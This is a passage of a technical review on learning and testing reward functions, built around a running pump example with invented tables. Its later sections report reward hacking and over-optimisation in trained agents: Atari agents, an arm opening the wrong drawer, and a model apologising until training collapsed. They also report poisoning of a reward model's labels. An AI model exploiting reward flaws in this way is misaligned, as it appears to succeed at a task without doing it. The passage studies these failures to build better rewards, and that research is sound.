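A program that knew the true reward, not experts, generated all the labels in these tests, with random errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. The results therefore show that labels based on the true reward can repair an omission, but the tests did not check whether experts would supply such labels.

The program's errors were also relatively harmless because they were random. Repair still worked on the tomato task when the researchers increased the noise slightly. It did worse when they doubled the noise, which reduces a 90% chance of choosing correctly to 75%.

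A labeller who forgets a limit makes a more systematic error. Suppose the labeller looks only at output and chooses run C over run A. The written reward also ranks C first, so the method treats the pair as correctly ranked, and $L^{+}$ holds the correction near zero on both runs. Repair can therefore preserve an omission if the labeller forgets the same limit as the person who wrote the reward, which seems quite likely when one person does both jobs. It would be safer to have someone else choose, or to show the labeller the pressure next to the output.

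The number of labels is also a practical problem. One round of the pandemic task used 6,241 labels, more than the whole Novartis study. But those labels come from comparing each of 79 agent runs with each of 79 reference policy runs. An expert who could consistently rank the 158 runs would provide the same comparisons with much less work, although ranking that many six-month lockdown policies would still be hard.

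### Corrections on robots

Residual reward models did much better in the study that introduced them. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to what they call a prior reward. They tried three sources for the prior:

- a simple hand-written rule, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object plus the distance from the object to its goal
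- code written by the language model GPT-5
- a reward learned from demonstrations

A program that knew the true reward supplied most of the labels. It gave 5,000 labels for pressing a button, opening a door or unlocking one, 10,000 for sweeping an object into a hole, 1,000 for a walking four-legged robot and 500 for a two-legged one. The correction generally led to faster learning than starting from scratch, whichever prior it was added to. On two of the robot-arm tasks, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% after adding the correction.

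The prior also made the method less sensitive to bad labels. With 10% of labels reversed on the button task, agents with the hand-written prior succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a method that learned from scratch. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

Cao and colleagues then tested agents on a real robot arm, after training them in simulation with simulated labels:

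| Task | Training steps | Success from scratch | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and move it to a goal | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

For the second and third tasks, the written reward covered only the distance from the hand to the cube, so the labels had to supply the rest of the goal. In the walking tasks, the written reward covered only staying upright, and the labels supplied the goal of moving forward. These experiments show that preferences can supply missing parts of the main goal. They provide little evidence about limits, because success rates don't measure the harm an agent does along the way.

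This may also explain why the same method failed on the tomato task. A robot that moves its hand towards a cube is already making progress, so comparing its own runs shows what it should do next. In the tomato task, the agent stays at a sprinkler, and comparing its runs doesn't show what it should do instead. The paper on preference-based repair suggests a similar explanation for the difference.

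In one test of the robot method, five human volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot opening a window. Agents with the correction learned faster and succeeded more often than agents that learned from scratch. But the screen showed volunteers each clip's total true reward as a guide for difficult choices. They weren't relying on the number alone, since some preferred clips with lower totals because the other clips looked clumsy. Still, opening a window takes no special expertise, and an expert judging a new task would not have the true reward on screen.

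The design of this correction also restricts the limits it can learn. Cao and colleagues keep the correction between −1 and 1 at each step, and shrink the written reward if its values are too spread out. If we treat each pump run as a single step, dividing the written scores by their standard deviation of about 2.5 gives 3.2 for A, 4.0 for B and 5.6 for C. The correction can move each score by at most 1, so it can put B above C but not A above C. If breaking a limit raises the written reward enough, the correction can't outweigh that gain, however many labels it is trained on.

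### When a correction is the wrong choice

An uninformative hand-written reward is a poor starting point for a correction. When the researchers replaced the tomato reward with a random neural network, preference-based repair did not reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. A misleading reward can also slow learning. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a hand-written reward, their method still learned to press a button, partly because the correction receives the written reward as an input and can learn to invert it. But on the door-unlocking task, the method learned more slowly than one with no written reward.

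Revising by hand is better when the engineers can name what is missing. If they see that the pressure in run C is dangerous, they can add a pressure limit in one line and enforce it as a constraint. Learning the same limit through repair could take hundreds of labels and would produce a neural network that they can't easily read. A large enough gain in output could also outweigh the learned penalty. A learned correction is more useful when experts can tell that a run is bad but can't say which quantity the reward should have included.

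## How can a reward be tested before an agent is trained on it?

The engineers may now have three candidate rewards for the pump: the one they wrote, one learned entirely from preferences, and the written one with a learned correction. Engineers usually compare such rewards by holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often each reward scores the preferred run higher. A reward can do very well on this test and still leave out a limit.

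When 1% of runs breach the pressure ceiling, 1.98% of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one breach. Suppose a reward has no penalty for pressure but ranks every other pair correctly. Its accuracy is at least

$$100\% - 1.98\% = 98.02\%$$

and probably a little higher, because some breaching runs also have the lower output. Labelling mistakes make the omission even harder to see. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, a perfect reward agrees with 95% of their labels, and the reward with no pressure penalty agrees with at least 93.2%. An engineer who sees 93.2% can't tell whether the rest is careless labelling or a missing limit.

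Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that accuracy on a test set only covers situations like those in the set, and that training an agent changes which situations occur.

### Testing the goal and the limit separately

The engineers can avoid this problem by constructing test pairs instead of drawing them at random. They need four kinds:

- Goal pairs have the same safe pressure and different outputs, such as 10 and 12 at a pressure of 8. The higher output should win.
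- Limit pairs have the same output, but one run breaches the ceiling, such as pressures of 9 and 11 at an output of 12. These are minimal pairs, because they differ only in whether the run respects one limit. The safe run should win.
- Trade-off pairs give the breaching run a higher output. The safe run should still win, whether the breach gains 2 units or 20.
- Permitted pairs give one run both a higher output and a higher pressure, but keep both pressures below the ceiling. The higher output should win, and a reward that is merely cautious will get these wrong.

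In medicine, permitted cases matter as much as forbidden ones. If patients with kidney failure must not take a drug, the test should also include patients with healthy kidneys who need it.

The engineers can make these pairs by editing a record of measurements, without running the pump above 10, because a reward is calculated only from such a record. If vibration usually accompanies a breach, some of the limit pairs should contain a breach without vibration.

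The people who decide the right answers for the test should not have labelled the training data or written the reward, because any limit they forgot there would be missing from the test too. They should also judge whether each run is acceptable, separately from which run is better, since even clinicians sometimes choose an answer they have rated less safe.

The results below are invented. Each cell shows how many of 50 pairs a reward ranks correctly.

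| Invented test pairs | Written reward | Learned reward | Written reward plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Limit | 0 (all ties) | 49 | 50 |
| Trade-off, breach gains 2 | 0 | 48 | 49 |
| Trade-off, breach gains 20 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Permitted | 50 | 14 | 48 |

The written reward gives both members of every limit pair the same score, so it leaves out pressure entirely. If it included pressure but gave it too little weight, it would rank the limit pairs correctly and fail only on trade-offs.

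The learned reward penalises runs above the pressure ceiling but misranks most pairs in which both runs are permitted. It ranks outputs well when pressure is constant, so it has probably learned to penalise pressure at any level. An agent trained on it would run the pump too gently. More training labels in which experts prefer a safe run at high pressure should help.

The corrected reward's penalty for breaches is too small. The engineers can measure the penalty without asking an expert. If the score falls by 5 when pressure crosses the ceiling and rises by 1 for each extra unit of output, a breach raises the score whenever it adds more than 5 units. The engineers could increase the penalty or enforce the ceiling as a constraint.

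The learned reward ranks 204 of the 250 pairs correctly and the corrected reward ranks 200, so an average would make them look about equally good even though they have opposite faults. The written reward could still score 98% on randomly drawn pairs.

A perfect result on 50 pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A reward that fails on 5.8% of such pairs still has a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 300 pairs without an error.

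The main weakness of this test is that somebody has to know about a limit to write a minimal pair for it. To look for limits that nobody has named, the engineers could find the runs on which the three rewards disagree most and show them to new experts. This won't reveal a limit that all three rewards lack.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The agreement score that helped people tune rewards in the lunar lander and food-and-water studies is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced it as an adaptation of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. For every pair of runs that an expert has compared, it checks which run has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is then

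$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree, $Q$ is the number on which they disagree, $X$ counts ties in the reward alone, and $Y$ counts ties in the expert's judgments alone. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The engineers rank the pump's runs B, A, C, while ranking them by output gives C, B, A. The two rankings agree on one pair of runs (B above A) and disagree on the other two, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Subtracting one point from the output score per unit of excess pressure doesn't change the ranking, so the coefficient stays the same. Subtracting four points per unit makes the ranking match the engineers', which raises the coefficient to 1.

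When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 98.02% becomes 0.96, so the coefficient, like accuracy, can be high even when the reward misses a rare limit. The engineers should therefore calculate it separately for each kind of pair. On the limit pairs, where the written reward always ties, the formula divides zero by zero, so a plain count works better. Muslimani and colleagues leave to future work a version that identifies which part of a reward is wrong.

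The coefficient can also be applied to gambles, which makes it more useful for testing limits. It can then show that a penalty is too small even when the reward ranks every certain outcome correctly. In a driving example from the original paper, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. An expert who would rather stay parked agrees with the reward about the order of the three certain outcomes but not about the gamble. To match this expert with the other scores unchanged, the reward would have to score a crash below −90.

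In the lunar lander study, one of the researchers acted as the domain expert and labelled 148 pairs of video clips, and participants watched 15 of them. All participants saw each clip's return under their current weights, whether or not they also saw the coefficient, so the coefficient mostly saved people from counting disagreements themselves. Its effect on successful landings was large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). People who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload (2.81 versus 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7).

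They still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 in the other group. Tuning this often against the same pairs can overfit the weights to those pairs, so a final test needs new ones. The number of pairs also matters, because 15 pump pairs drawn at random would have only a 26% chance of including any with exactly one breach.

Because tuning took so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss. A count of correct pairs gives a computer no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth curve. If $\Delta$ is the preferred run's return minus the other run's, the loss for that pair is

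$$1 - \tanh(\alpha \Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the curve rises. With the 148 lunar lander labels, agents trained on the resulting reward landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but this difference was not significant. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the researchers used labels that favoured timid driving. The new loss gave collisions a penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.8 under the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.5 in the game's default reward.

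However, the new loss could be worse at learning rare limits. It gives little weight to pairs that the current reward gets badly wrong, which Muslimani and colleagues consider an advantage because many of these are labelling errors. But a reward that omits a limit can also get correctly labelled pairs badly wrong. Suppose the current reward measures only output, so that run B scores 4 less than run C. With $\alpha = 1$, the engineers' preference for B has less than 1/700 of the influence on the score that it would have under the Bradley-Terry loss. The label has more influence early in training, when all the scores are close together, so whether the reward learns the limit may depend on $\alpha$ and the starting point.

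### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, they can measure how far another reward is from it without choosing pairs or training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed a way to do this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, because people can miss errors in a reward when they only watch the trained agent. For the pump, suppose a learned reward ranks the runs B, C, A, while the engineers rank them B, A, C. The agent chooses B, and the reward looks perfect. If a worn motor later makes B impossible, the agent will choose C, although the engineers prefer A.

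Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. For example, it might pay the agent for opening a valve and charge it for closing the valve again. Over a long run, these payments cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

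Gleave and colleagues call their measure Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has two stages:

1. Convert both rewards to a standard form in which the effect of shaping disappears. This involves adding to each reward a correction based on its average over randomly drawn states and actions.
2. Find the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

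The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC can show that a reward omits a rarely breached limit even when the reward's accuracy is high, because a correlation depends on the size of a penalty as well as the order of the runs. Suppose the tested reward is output alone, and the true reward is output minus 20 if a run breaches the ceiling. Suppose also that 1% of runs breach it, and that output has a standard deviation of 2.5 and is unrelated to breaches. Ignoring shaping, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.78, so the distance is 0.33. If the penalty is 200, the distance rises to 0.66. The tested reward's accuracy is at least 98% in both cases.

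Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The bound is proportional to a factor $K$, which grows as the chosen transitions become less representative of the ones agents will encounter, so poor coverage weakens this guarantee too. If a certain breach makes up 1% of the chosen transitions but 50% of what a trained agent does at some step, $K$ is at least 50.

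*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first stage evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values can be inaccurate. For example, a random draw might pair a pressure of 5 with a pressure of 15 one step later, a jump the old pump could never produce.

Skalse and colleagues developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between rewards that takes account of how the environment behaves. STARC ignores scaling, shaping, and differences that average out over the possible results of an action. Suppose a valve setting causes a breach 5% of the time. A penalty of 20 for each breach then averages 1 per use of the setting, so STARC treats it as equivalent to a penalty of 1 every time the agent uses the setting. On a new pump where the setting causes a breach half the time, the first penalty averages 10 and the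 second is still 1, so the engineers would need to recalculate the distance for that pump.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward, relative to the range of returns that the true reward allows. EPIC gives neither bound in that form. The researchers also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

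The exact distances are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the distance should have been zero. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the true reward and its negative. The rewards came out in the expected order, but nobody could have chosen a sensible pass mark in advance.

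Neither measure can be used to check the zero point of a learned safety cost, because adding a constant at every step changes neither one. The engineers would have to check separately that the cost is positive for runs that breach a limit and negative for safe ones.

The larger problem is that both measures need a true reward to show whether a candidate is right, and engineers who had one would not need to learn it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable when errors are random, but if every labeller forgot the pressure limit, all the rewards could agree and still be wrong.

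### Audits of language-model reward models

Auditors can test reward models that score written answers on near-minimal pairs, made by editing an answer to change one feature and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon. They tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. For each feature, they also collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs.

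The models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, conflict was most frequent for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and least frequent for lists, at about 15%. They favoured lists 89.5% of the time, but conflict was low because people usually liked lists too. Since a strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a mistake, an audit needs human judgments as well as edits.

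In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model favoured long answers, as expected. But several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their error is like that of the pump reward that fails permitted pairs.

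Two of their other findings are closer to limits that an expert might care about. Adding an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so training on these rewards could make a medical chatbot less likely to express uncertainty. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time on questions that each model got right without the suggestion.

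Fein and colleagues then removed the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to length, position in a list and expressed uncertainty. This reduced all three biases in many of the tests, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. That score alone would not have shown the improvement. The method did not work for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

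In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) changed a small share of a reward model's training labels and made it much worse at judging safety, while its score on ordinary chat stayed almost the same.

Edited pairs rarely differ only in the intended attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that a language model asked to change only an answer's sentiment also tends to correct its typos. A reward model might then favour the edited answer for its spelling. They therefore rewrite the answer twice, first changing the sentiment and then changing it back, and compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so its effect on the scores should cancel.

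The proof that this works assumes that the stray changes are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the score. The second assumption would fail for a reward that treats safety as a firm limit, because better spelling might raise the score of a safe answer but not that of a dangerous one.

*DynaCF* (2026) rejects edits that share too few words with the original, with stricter thresholds for mathematics and code. This isn't enough for limits either, because deleting "not" from "do not take this drug if you have kidney failure" keeps nearly every word but reverses the advice. An expert still needs to read the pairs.

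A reward model can also rank a pair correctly by a dangerously small margin. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far a model's confidence falls when an irrelevant detail changes, such as a typo in the question or the format of the answer. If a safe answer's lead drops from 3 points to 0.2, the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing it falls from 95% to 55%. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but a much smaller improvement in some other quality of the unsafe answer can now make it score higher.

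Auditors can analyse existing answers instead of editing them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark answers for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature contributed to a reward model's score. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, where scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. Before training on preferences about helpfulness and harm, the figures were −0.85 and 1.40, so the training made the reward model favour harmless answers. But an average of 2.09 looks more like a penalty than a constraint, and the estimate can't show whether the model scores a few very dangerous answers differently.

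The same reward model disagreed with 26% of the human labels. Some of these labels may have been wrong, since the language model that marked the features often disagreed with them too. The reward model was also small and is now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current reward models.

An audit can start even earlier, with the preference labels. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several sets of human preferences and found that votes from general chatbot arenas, where users compare two answers, did not noticeably favour less harmful responses. Structured formatting was relevant to 71% of those comparisons and ethical considerations to 19%. A reward fitted to these votes would be based on far more evidence about formatting than about ethics.

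## What does training on a reward reveal about it?

Training tests a reward on any run the agent can produce, not only the runs somebody thought to include in test pairs, because it keeps moving the agent towards whatever scores highest. A reward can therefore rank every known example correctly and still train an agent to behave dangerously.

Suppose the engineers' labels cover pressures up to 13. The learned reward gives one point per unit of output, subtracts 20 for a breach and ranks every labelled pair correctly. Then the agent finds that closing a relief valve produces an output of 40 at a pressure of 35, a run very different from any the engineers labelled. The reward for this run is 40 − 20 = 20, twice the score of run B, so training will teach the agent to close the valve.

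Small random errors in a reward also cause trouble when training searches many behaviours. Suppose some useless behaviours are each truly worth 0, and the reward misjudges each one by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring of ten will score about 8 on average, less than run B's 10, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 16.

### Can the reward train a fresh agent?

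When people label an agent's behaviour during training, its good behaviour is weak evidence about the reward, because each round of labels can correct whatever the agent has just started doing wrong. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested the finished reward without these corrections in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They took the reward from the most successful run in each of nine video games, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

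Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on the learned reward after they stopped collecting labels. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that trained while labels were still arriving. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting labels, as Christiano and colleagues had in Pong.

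McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for the causes of these relearning failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. A program that knew this reward supplied 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, with totals such as 1 million or 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each.

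The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran, but the worse the fresh agents did. The number of labels was always the same, so the likely cause is what the clips showed. With 8 million steps, most of the clips came from an agent that already ran well, while with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a reward based almost entirely on good running gives poor guidance to a fresh agent, which starts out flailing. If they are right, an agent that quickly learns to keep the pump below 10 will leave the engineers with few breaches to label.

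The second task was a 20 × 20 grid that a wall divides into an inside and an outside, with a gap two cells wide. The agent should stay inside. Here the researchers compared two designs for the reward, each with 2,500 comparisons and 20 repeats:

| Design of the reward | Fresh agents compared with the original agents |
|---|---|
| One neural network | Some did much better, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero |
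| Average of five networks | All did at least as well |

The original agents performed about equally well under both designs, so watching them would not have revealed the difference. They rarely went outside, so there were few labels there, and single networks gave some outside cells falsely high scores. Averaging five networks reduced these errors. The researchers calculated the fresh agents' policies directly from the reward, so poor training can't explain the failures.

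In a third task, on a smaller grid, training the original agent longer did not noticeably hurt the fresh ones, although the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew. The causes may therefore depend on the task, and McKinney and colleagues warn that their remedies may not work at larger scale. Still, it seems clear that engineers who want to know what a reward contains have to train new agents on it.

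### How over-optimisation grows

A reward that trains a fresh agent well at first can still fail if training continues. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the first scaling laws for this over-optimisation in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, the gold model's score first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model, and then fell.

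The divergence measures how far optimisation has moved the answers away from what the original model would write. If a program generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the conventional figure is

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for how the number of labels matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true quality follows a normal distribution, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

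$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this bound, so the divergence that engineers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each learned reward could reach rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no errors. Over the tested range, $M$ grows 500-fold but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows by only about 40%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a reward with more labels of the same kind.

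Recent training runs show that the problem persists in current methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, a model trained on medical rubrics kept improving on the training judge's score, which reached 72%. Its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when the researchers randomly left out about half of the criteria at each step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that was rewarded for searching, citing and formatting as well as for being correct. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

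*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the decline depends on whether the reward's errors favour behaviour that training can amplify. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, so the language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

### Success and failure can rise together

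All these measurements look for a fall in overall quality. An agent can also get better at the main goal while it breaks a limit more often, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers and trained it on Robometer, a learned reward that scores video of the robot. Separately, they recorded how often the robot opened the right drawer and how often it failed by opening another one:

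| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last increase is well within the margin of error. When the researchers moved the trained policies to a physical robot, those trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

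The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate had risen, and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, with an AUROC of 0.850. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the initial policy, the ideal result multiplies each run's initial probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the run's score. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. Light training makes a type of outcome more common whenever its average score is higher than the average over all runs, even if successful runs score higher still.

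The pump can have the same problem. Say that 80% of an untrained agent's runs stall and score 0, 10% are good and score 10, and 10% breach the pressure ceiling and score 8. The reward ranks the three correctly, yet the formula gives:

| Strength of training | Stalled | Good | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Light ($\beta = 4$) | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| Strong ($\beta = 1$) | 0% | 88% | 12% |

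As training gets stronger, breaches nearly triple before they decline. If breaches had the highest scores, strong training would instead make nearly every run a breach. Engineers who measure an agent only once could therefore judge the reward to be better or worse than it is.

Developers can also use the formula as a check before training. They run the initial policy, record which runs break the limit, and see whether those runs score higher on average than the runs they could replace. On the drawer task, the average was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. It needed 120 to 512 runs, while a single training run used 5,040. But it works only if the initial policy sometimes breaks the limit and somebody recognises that it has.

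### Discounting uncertain scores

One response to over-optimisation is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is their spread and $\sigma_h$ is the spread among annotators. The other symbols are adjustable weights, so $\beta$ has a different meaning here. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an action worth 20 whose spreads are 3 and 1 scores only 4. An undisputed action worth 10 keeps its full score and wins.

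In a grid with three traps that gave a tempting reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. The reward collected also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23, though much of the original reward came from the traps. In a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0. The agent's behavior was less harmful, but its return was still negative even though reaching the goal was worth 10, so it is doubtful that the agent did its actual task well.

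The test's design also favoured the method. The annotators were programs, and Singha designed one of them to give erratic scores at the traps, so the annotators disagreed exactly where the danger was. A limit that the labels omit may cause no disagreement. In a language-model test by Liu, Sun and Zheng (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026), using a group of reward models brought only a limited improvement over the starting policy.

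### Staying close to a known policy

Another response is to keep the agent close to a reference policy, such as the pump's old controller. Language-model training usually does this by penalising differences in how the two policies choose each action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalising differences in the occupancy measure instead, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step differs little from it in any single action, but the patient's blood sugar can end up far outside the healthy range.

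They also replace the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which puts a much heavier penalty on states the old controller rarely visited. Suppose an agent spends half its time above the pressure ceiling. If the old controller spent 1% of its time there, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 24. If it spent 0.1%, they are about 2.8 and 249.

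Laidlaw and colleagues tested both approaches on the four tasks later used for preference-based repair. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Flawed reward, no limit | Limit on actions (KL) | Limit on occupancy ($\chi^2$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
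| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting occupancy prevented disaster on every task. On traffic and insulin, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved. On the pandemic task, whose reward leaves out political cost altogether, it achieved only 11%. That makes sense, because staying near past behaviour can prevent disaster but gives an agent no information about what the reward omits. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each limit by the true reward it produced, which Liu and colleagues note is impossible when nobody knows the true reward.

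A small measured divergence may not be safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% early in training, although its divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure measured divergence between whole answers, expected accuracy could have changed by only about 8 points. It is therefore probably an average over the small pieces of text that the model writes one at a time, and slight changes to each piece can add up over a long answer.

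Occupancy is harder to measure because a separate neural network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that agents still visited states the reference policy had never reached, partly because this network was undertrained. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

### A training test for the pump

Any of these methods might reduce breaches without teaching the agent anything about pressure, simply by making it timid. To tell the difference, the engineers can run the following test in a simulator:

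1. Freeze the written reward, the learned reward and the written reward with its learned correction. Fit the two learned parts several times, since one fit may be lucky.
2. Train at least five fresh agents on each reward, with the same algorithm and settings.
3. Save every agent after increasing amounts of training, up to several times the usual amount.
4. Measure output and breaches separately, from the simulated gauges and not from any reward. Use the old pump, which can't exceed an output of about 10 safely, and a better one that delivers 14 at a pressure of 8.

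With three agents per reward, even the clearest possible result, where every agent trained on one reward breaches less than every agent trained on the other, would happen by chance one time in ten. With five agents per reward, the chance is one in 126.

Two extra comparisons help to explain the results. In one, the engineers refit the correction after replacing every pair that contains a breach with a pair that does not. In the other, they train agents on the written reward but keep them close to the old controller. The results below are invented:

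| Reward | Breaches on old pump, short training | Breaches on old pump, long training | Output on better pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 40% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Learned | 3% | 2% | 9.1 |
| Written plus correction | 4% | 2% | 13.6 |
| Written plus correction, no breach labels | 38% | 97% | 13.8 |
| Written, close to old controller | 2% | 5% | 8.9 |

The correction's result would show that the labels added information about the limit. Agents trained with the correction rarely breach the limit, even after long training, and they hold back only when the pressure requires it. This benefit disappears without the labels on breaches.

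Agents trained on the learned reward avoid breaches just as well, but on the better pump they produce almost 5 units less than they safely could. Agents that only imitate the old controller do about the same, so general caution is enough to explain the result. The learned reward may still contain some information about pressure, but this test gives no evidence of it.

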